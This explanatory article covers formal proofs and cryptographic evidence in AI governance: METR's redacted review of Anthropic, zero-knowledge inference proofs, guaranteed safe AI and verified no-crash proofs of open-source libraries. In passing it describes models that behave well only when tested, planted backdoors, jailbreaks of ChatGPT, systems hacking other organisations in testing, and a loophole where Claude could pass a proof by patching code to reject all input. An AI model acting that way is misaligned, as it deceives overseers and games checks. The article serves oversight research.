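# Formal Methods and Cryptographic Assurance in AI Governance: What They Establish and What Must Still Be Trusted

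## What are formal proofs and cryptographic evidence?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system, most often a computer program, has a precisely stated property. Cryptographic evidence is a looser category that includes digital signatures, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and signed reports from hardware. These tools let one party check something about a file or a computation without taking the word of the party that holds it. Both fields are much older than today's AI systems. They matter to AI governance (the laws, contracts and voluntary commitments that bind AI developers) because developers make many claims that outsiders cannot check.

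A developer tells customers and regulators which model answers their questions, how its staff tested that model and which rules the company follows. Most of the material behind these statements stays inside the company. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds, are a trade secret and a target for thieves. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains why the company does not publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives chosen evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

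### A finding without its evidence

One of those evaluators is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that either covered about 11 weeks or was supplied over that time. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

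The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who cannot see it therefore cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

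Redaction had already made a difference in this case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared a public report from August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

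On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy does not rule out confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This would let a few more people see the evidence, but everyone else would still depend on their judgement.

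The evaluators also depend on the developer. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR said afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

### Proving a small program correct

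A sorting routine is enough to introduce the vocabulary of formal proof. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. The specification is the precise statement of the property to prove, and the programmer writes: no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. In symbols, if the output is y₁, …, yₙ, then yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j. Here is a program that meets the specification, with its proof, in the language Lean:

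```lean
def sort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that the output is in order for any input. The proof is a single fact from Lean's library, that an empty list is in order because it contains no pair of numbers that could be out of order. This useless routine has a valid proof because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

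To fix this, the programmer must require every value to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the two lists have the same length and contain the same values is not enough. A routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3 would still pass, since both lists have three entries and contain only the values 1 and 3. For plain numbers, the requirement on counts and the requirement on order together leave only one correct output for each input.

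The specification gap is the difference between what a specification says and what people meant or needed. Validation is the search for this gap. It checks whether the specification describes the right behavior, rather than whether the program meets the specification. Even the repaired specification has gaps for some uses. It sets no limit on how long the routine may take, and if the buyer wanted the largest number first, the proof is about a program that sorts in the wrong order. Finding these gaps requires someone who knows what the list is for.

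A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, and the result does not depend on whether a person or an AI system found the proof. A proof can also cover cases that testing cannot reach. If a routine processes lists, a thousand test runs give direct evidence about a thousand lists, whereas a theorem can cover the infinite number of possible lists. Programmers typically prove such a theorem by induction, showing that the routine handles the empty list and that if it handles every list of n items, it also handles every list of n + 1.

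The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. The proof checker must have no bug that makes it accept an invalid step. The compiler must translate the program faithfully, the processor must execute it as its manual describes, and the program that runs must be the one in the theorem.

### The cryptographic tools

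A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If METR had published a hash of its unredacted report in November, a committee that later received a copy could hash it and confirm that it was the same document. The match would not show whether the document was accurate. A hash also does not reliably hide the contents of a file. If somebody published the hash of a single figure such as 1.97, an outsider could hash all thousand numbers from 0.00 to 9.99 to find the match.

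A digital signature links a document to a key. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. A valid signature on a safety report shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that text. The text may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

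With a commitment, a developer can fix data now without revealing them. One simple method is to choose a long random number r and publish c = H(r, m), where H is a hash function and m is the data. The random number prevents others from guessing m and checking the guess against the hash. When the developer later reveals r and m, anyone can recompute c, and the developer has no practical way to find different data that fit. Developers can also commit to model weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the size of a FlashProve commitment as 6.5 megabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic released the prototype in November 2026. A commitment shows that the data have not changed since it was published, but it does not show that they were the right data, so a company can still commit to one model and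 serve another.

Zero-knowledge proofs address that last problem. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose a colour-blind checker doubts that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different. The checker holds one in each hand, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees colour can always tell whether the checker swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, that person would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This probability of accepting a false statement is called the soundness error, and the checker can make it as small as they like by adding rounds. The checker is then convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red.

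For an AI model, the statement to be proved is that the weights behind a published commitment produced this reply to this prompt. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, say such a proof is useful because a provider may secretly use a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the risks that a routing service substitutes another model or an attacker alters the reply on the way. The proofs in FlashProve are succinct, meaning short and much quicker to check than the computation they concern. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that checking one takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without access to the weights. Producing one takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Even a perfect proof would not show that the reply is true or that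 the model is safe.

FlashProve has its own trusted base. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that these three agree. Someone has to check by reading the Lean statements by hand.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. In a typical design, the chip hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. A match is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded that software, provided that the manufacturer guarded its keys and nobody has tampered with the chip. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*,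 a comparison of these tools by the technology company noze, attestation is available now but protects only against the threats that the vendor declares. For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, those threats do not include sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation also does not show that the expected software does what its users need.

### From verifiable claims to hired auditors

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) made an influential case for organising AI oversight around claims that outsiders can check. It observed that developers had published many ethics principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether anyone followed them. It compared this with aviation, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. The paper called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements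 that evidence and argument can make more or less likely.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware, including third-party auditing, audit trails and security features in AI chips. Formal verification was discussed in an appendix. They said explicitly that they used "verify" more loosely than mathematicians do. A formal proof aims at certainty under stated assumptions, and they expected most claims about AI development to fall short of that. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

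In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (March 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) held that companies should be responsible for proving that their AI systems perform as claimed, and offered certification by an independent body as one way to do so. It considered mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical and noted the concern that licensing would favour established firms.

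The current American arrangement is voluntary and relies on auditors. The White House launched its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines for the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, none of which requires the auditors to finish any work. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.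 The commitment to board review is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date.

Auditors can weigh messy evidence that no theorem covers, as METR did, and cryptography can strengthen their work. Constantin mentions that evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. But both kinds of checking need a definite claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.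 The practical option for such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a proof can support at most some of its steps.

The table sets out claims that a regulator might want checked, starting with the most precise.

| Claim | Evidence that could bear on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same report that the company's board read in August | A hash or commitment published in August, with a signature | Whether the report is accurate |
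| The program that controls access to the weights follows its written rule | Formal verification | Whether the rule is the right one, and whether the trusted base is sound |
| The model that answers customers is the one that evaluators tested | A commitment to the weights and a zero-knowledge proof for each reply | Whether the tests were good and the model is safe |
| This server is running the approved software | Attestation | Physical tampering, the manufacturer's reliability and faults in the software |
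| AI has doubled the pace of the company's research | An outside assessment with access to internal data | Whether others would read the redacted evidence in the same way |
| The model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's work | Tests, monitoring records and expert judgement, set out in a safety case | How far the tests predict behaviour in new situations |

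## What is the case for resting AI governance on proof?

METR's findings about Anthropic are useful only to people who trust METR. Some computer scientists argue that mathematical proof could replace part of an auditor's work without requiring that trust, even when an AI system is far more capable than the people who oversee it. Their argument starts from the difference between finding an answer and checking one.

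In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, which are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The search had reportedly taken Cole "three years of Sundays". Anyone can multiply the two numbers on paper in an hour or so, and the product is the same whether or not Cole was honest. Formal proofs are lopsided in the same way, and the advocates build on this as follows:

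1. Testing alone cannot show that a very capable AI system is safe enough.
2. AI can find proofs that people would never find or could not afford.
3. A small program can check such a proof, whoever or whatever found it.
4. People can state what safety requires precisely enough for a proof to establish it.
5. So people can use a powerful AI system without trusting it, as long as they accept only work that comes with a valid proof.
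6. Rivals and regulators can each run the same check on their own machines.
7. So oversight can rest on those checks, and nobody has to take the developer's word.

Items 5 and 7 are conclusions. The rest are premises that a critic can deny.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests are not enough. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that testers have no practical way to find. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

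Testing can miss rare failures even without any deception. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles safely, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That overstates what the test shows, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing its first million without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one failure in N miles, a tester needs about 3N miles without a failure, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. At that confidence, showing a rate below one failure in a billion miles takes about three billion miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

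When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote, AI's ability to find proofs was largely a forecast. It is now in practical use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, now bases funding calls on the premise that AI can find proofs. One call uses the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", as quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

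Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a payment program, with a proof that the program never pays out more than an account holds. An employee runs the checker, and if the proof contains a bad step, the checker rejects it and the bank has lost only some time. If the proof is valid, the program follows the rule even if the AI system was trying to ruin the bank. But the proof covers only that rule. The program might still send account numbers to a thief, because nobody asked for a proof that it would not. The sorting routine that returned an empty list satisfied a carelessly written specification by accident, whereas a hostile AI system could search for such gaps.

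The bank therefore still has to trust its own specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for an ARIA programme, Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help draft those too. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) supports this, provided others can independently inspect the resulting evidence.

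*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts two kinds of news from the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked other organisations during testing, while an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that anyone could check. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, concludes that governments need public, standardised testing tools with formal reasoning checks built in. The contrast also shows how hard that will be, because a rule such as "do not break into other people's computers" is much harder to specify exactly than what counts as a solution to a mathematical problem.

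The premise about rivals requires more than a good proof checker, which two governments that distrust each other can each write and run themselves. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to data centres, using very small trusted devices for jobs such as hashing and comparing records. The two governments must also agree on what to prove, and each needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually running. Ammann treats this as unfinished work, since a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it".

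Proofs from different tools are also hard to combine. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, describes the field's past successes as "islands of trust". A regulator may receive separate proofs about a program, the compiler and the chip, each in its own formal language, and still have no proof about the whole machine.

### Proof as the only path

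The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious version of the argument in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that intelligence does not help anyone do the impossible. If engineers have proved that no sequence of inputs will open a digital lock without its key, even a superintelligent system cannot find such a sequence.

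They propose to build on code that carries its own proof, which a computer checks before running the code. Hardware would likewise perform a physical action only with a valid proof that the action met a formal specification. Because it is hard to prove anything about neural networks, AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as code that is easier to verify. The pair would use physics to describe the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the pair's work for the "very ambitious" option of deriving world models from physical laws, and warn that the computing needed would be immense.

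Omohundro has elsewhere stated the goal more carefully. He says engineers should use tools like Lean to build formal models of their systems and prove that no attacker in a "specified class" can violate a stated safety requirement, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. The proof applies only to attackers in that class. If the class includes only people who attack over the network, the theorem doesn't protect against someone who bribes an engineer.

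The claim that proof is the *only* path is harder to defend than the claim that it would help. ChatGPT's first day shows that months of testing can miss serious weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out that some combination of testing, monitoring and research into how models work could be enough. If "controllable" means "guaranteed to stay under control", proof is necessary almost by definition, and the question becomes whether society needs a guarantee that strong.

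### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple, Skalse and 13 other researchers in proposing a broader family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
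- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

There may be several world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Under the definition, the specification must encode society's risk criteria, which should ideally come from collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative, but it may be a proof certificate, a probability bound, a guarantee that holds in the limit, or something comparable. The world model must cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible.

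An insulin pump under AI control shows why the world model, specification and verifier are all necessary. Without a world model, engineers could prove that the pump never exceeds a set dose, but a patient who has skipped lunch could still come to harm. With equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, they could aim to prove that a patient's chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day is below one in a million. That limit is the specification. The verifier must then show that the pump's choices meet it for every possible sensor reading and the whole range of patients the equations allow.

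"Guaranteed" covers several strengths of evidence. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The next is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest, for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, is an *estimate* of that limit that converges with more computing time. Such an estimate can be wrong when someone relies on it. A regulator who accepted "guaranteed safe" as a label would need to ask which of these the developer had supplied.

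Under the proposal, developers could build the AI in any way, even as a neural network that nobody understands, provided that the verifier can establish that the network or its output meets the specification. People could then use systems they do not trust. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof in the legal sense, so that developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability would have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

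### Verifying the software and chips around AI

A more modest version of the case applies proof to the software around the model rather than to the model's behaviour. This software controls who may copy the weights and what an AI agent can reach on a network, and it keeps customers' data separate. Engineers know how to write specifications for such programs. A proof that a model cannot get past its access controls by any route the specification covers would hold whether or not the model was trying to evade them.

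*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes one attempt, an ARIA-funded project called Keystone. Researchers, including teams at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, are using AI to build verified software for serving language models. Serving software often runs many customers' queries on the same chip, so a fault could expose one customer's queries to another or deny service to all of them.

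*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, recommends formal methods for the most critical parts of data centres with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. These limits make the design unsuitable for general use, and RAND suggests it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes mechanisms in AI chips that would produce reliable evidence about how people develop and use AI, and could also enforce particular limits on its use.

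Formal verification competes for money and attention with many other ways of making AI systems more secure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks these approaches, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research.

The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, behind developing a national deterrence strategy (first), hardware protection for AI systems while they run (fourth), and methods for auditing AI companies (seventh). Formal verification was also not among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective. With so few participants, a difference of one or two places means little, and the ranking reflects what they thought urgent rather than what would work. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company whose products match the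 recommendation on formal verification.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved from the ambitious end of this range towards the modest end. According to Ammann, who directs it, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would then help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that stand between an AI and the world and let through only what they can verify. This plan was close to making guaranteed safe AI a rule for everybody.

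The second thesis, from May 2026, gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million meant for fine-tuning models into tools for formal modelling and proof. Presumably general-purpose models had become good enough at this work that training specialised ones looked like poor value. The second is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

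The tools are still meant to work without anyone having to trust the AI that finds the proofs. One planned system is a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that many AI agents can contribute at once without anyone vetting them. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, with software to flag edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part of the programme is research into how people affected by a system could have a say in what counts as an acceptable risk in its specification.

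The gatekeeper plan would have used proof to limit what powerful AI systems could do, whereas the new plan mainly uses it to protect the things that such systems, or people using them, might attack. This matters for governance because a developer who ignores the programme faces better-defended targets but no new constraint. Ammann also admits that the benefit the programme can draw from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A checker can reject a bad proof, but it cannot make an uncooperative system search for a good one or help people write an accurate specification.

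### Can proof compete?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to several of these plans because advocates of formal verification promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on automatically generated inputs, still wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of methods.

Hatfield-Dodds first argues that using AI to write verified software *instead of* building generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Nobody has written a conventional program that converses as well as a language model, and explicit code is unlikely to overtake machine learning at what machine learning does best. People should use verified software where it performs better, but neural networks will do the remaining tasks, and somebody will have to deal with their risks.

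Dalrymple and colleagues can answer this objection because their scheme lets developers keep the neural network and verify the system around it. Ammann describes one arrangement for physical systems such as power grids. A main controller runs the system, a monitor watches it, and a backup controller can take over. A certificate covers the behaviour of the three together. If the main controller is a neural network, the operator keeps most of its performance, losing some only when the backup takes over. This answer is good for a grid because engineers can specify which voltages are dangerous and have a safe state to fall back on. It is much weaker for an assistant that drafts contracts or advises patients, because nobody has a formal rule for when the backup should take over.

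Even a small loss of performance matters if competitors can avoid it. Aircraft makers accept expensive certification because their rivals must do the same, and the plan to put the burden of proof on AI developers relies on a similar obligation. ARIA's judgement that an international consensus is unlikely to come in time therefore strengthens the objection, however expensive proofs turn out to be.

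Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world of safe AI tools would not last, because a trivial loop can turn a tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat. Proofs about the tool do not cover the agent, which is one reason Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified software cannot replace research on AI safety. Chips that enforce limits on use, as Ammann and Dalrymple propose, might block some of these loops, but would not stop those that run on other chips or look like permitted work.

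The last objection is to world models. Hatfield-Dodds thinks guaranteed safe AI leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

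Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for synthesising DNA should have to verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro's general answer, in a comment on the critique *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is to design systems so that people *can* verify their safety. An engineer could prove only that the machine refuses any sequence that is not on an approved list. This is feasible to prove because it concerns a lookup in a file. Experts would still have to determine by other means which sequences are safe to put on the list, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

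### Where the disagreement lies

Hatfield-Dodds does not deny that a small program can check a long proof, and AI has since weakened the old complaint that proofs are too expensive to produce. The dispute is mainly over whether people can state what safety requires, including whatever the statement assumes about the world. It is also over whether developers who accept only verified actions can keep up with those who do not, or whether governments can hold all developers to the same rule. The word "only" in Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle adds the premise that no other kind of safety research could provide enough confidence.

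Some versions depend on these premises more than others. If nobody ever finds a workable formal definition of harm, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for AGI would fail however easy proofs became to produce, and guaranteed safe AI would be limited to narrow uses such as the insulin pump. The plan to verify servers and chips would be mostly unaffected, because engineers can already define what it means to keep one customer's data out of another's reach.

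## What has been proved about real software?

A proof that a server keeps customers' data apart is built from small proofs about individual pieces of code. Suppose an AI developer keeps a list of the staff who may copy a model's weights, and this function, in the language C, looks up an employee's number in the list:

```c
int is_approved(const int *list, int n, int id) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
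        if (list[i] == id) return 1;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The function returns 1 as soon as it finds the number, and 0 if it reaches the end of the list without finding it. Indexes in C start at zero, so the n entries are list[0] to list[n − 1].

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which must be true when the function starts, is that n is not negative and the list holds n numbers. The postcondition, which must be true when the function finishes, is that the result is 1 if id is among the n entries and 0 if it is not.

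The hard part is the loop, which may run any number of times. To deal with all those cases at once, the prover looks for a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. This one works:

0 ≤ i ≤ n, and none of list[0], …, list[i − 1] equals id.

The proof then has four steps.

1. At the start, i is 0. There are no earlier entries, so the invariant holds.
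2. The body of the loop runs only if i < n, so list[i] is a real entry and the program can safely read it. If it equals id, the function returns 1, which is correct. If not, id is missing from the first i + 1 entries, and the invariant still holds after i goes up by one.
3. The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n. The invariant now covers the whole list, and 0 is the correct answer.
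4. The number n − i falls by one on each pass and never drops below zero, so the loop cannot run forever.

Suppose the programmer makes the common mistake of typing `i <= n` instead of `i < n`. Step 2 fails, because i could equal n and list[n] is outside the list. The program would read whatever is stored there. Most tests would still pass, because that value would rarely match anyone's number, but if it matched an outsider's number, the function would approve the outsider. Reading or writing outside the proper area of memory is called a memory-safety error, and attackers often exploit these.

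The theorem applies only if the calling code satisfies its precondition. The precondition is false if, for example, another function passes a list of 400 entries but gives its length as 500. Whoever verifies the whole program must therefore prove the precondition at every call. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the list while the loop is running.

Some tools automate much of this work. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, the programmer writes the conditions and invariants into the code and an automatic solver tries to fill in the proof steps. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that Dafny programmers often have to add such annotations to help the solver, and that most of them have never learned the logic involved. It proposes a tool that uses a language model to add the annotations. Solvers can also be unpredictable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing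 and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) notes that merely renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Users of Lean and Rocq spell out more of the proof themselves, which traditionally took much longer.

### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects from the 2000s showed that researchers could verify useful software in this way, and how much effort it took. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that its C code does what a more abstract description of the kernel requires. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 165,000 lines. That is 19 lines of proof, and roughly half a working day of verification, for every line of code.

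CompCert is a compiler for C. Its central theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the original does, provided the original's behaviour is well defined. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for the definitions of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof.

Later changes to the code also took a lot of work. After the seL4 team added one feature, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who were critics of formal verification, had predicted this problem in 1979. They argued that real programs change too often for anyone to keep their proofs up to date. A study of seL4 and other large developments, which Donaldson cites, suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as long would need a proof about four times as long.

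AI has changed these costs. Donaldson sees a sharp improvement in the models of late 2025. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote 125,000 lines of Lean proofs about cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code verified. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the programs and theorems differ, but half a day of an expert's time costs far more than a few dollars.

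### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest effort so far is a study that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published on 22 October 2026. It covers more than a hundred open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for common jobs such as reading a file format. Experts would have needed a long time to write specifications for them all, so the researchers reused tests that the libraries already had.

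The tests came from fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an image library might try to decode the bytes as a picture. A fuzzer can find only the crashes that its inputs trigger. The goal of the study was to prove that no input below a certain size would make the harness crash.

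Lim and colleagues, a group of fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, describe the method:

1. A compiler combines the library, the harness and all the other code they need into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn memory-safety errors into crashes, because such errors can otherwise corrupt data silently.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any of that statement by hand.
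3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The statement has this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB and every environment e, run(program, x, e) ends in a normal exit.

The environment e represents the memory layout and the operating system's responses, and the proof must cover every combination of these that the model allows. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that the programmers put into the code). Testing every possible input below 64 MB is impossible because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

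Step 4 has a loophole, because Claude could make any library crash-free by patching it to reject every input. The sorting routine that returned an empty list met its specification in a similar way. The researchers therefore penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. They also logged and audited every patch.

Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per harness. Cost is still an obstacle, and Lim and colleagues list among the next steps making proofs cheaper and reusing them for code that several libraries share.

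The work also turned up hundreds of bugs, some unnoticed for years. Some appear only on inputs tens of megabytes long, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem is about the patched version, so users benefit only if the maintainers adopt the patch or write another fix that someone then verifies.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The theorems cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers have Arm or x86 processors, which use different machine code, and much server software runs many threads at once. The size limit is easier to deal with because it is a setting that the researchers can raise before generating the statement again and repeating the proof.

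The harness is a more serious limit. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program requests 40 bytes twice. After the first request 24 bytes remain, so the library should cut the second request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the full 64 bytes and copies all 40, the last 16 from beyond the end of the stream. The harness for this library reads only once, so the no-crash theorem is true, and Lim and colleagues report that the method proves it. Programs that read twice, as the library's design allows, still trigger the bug.

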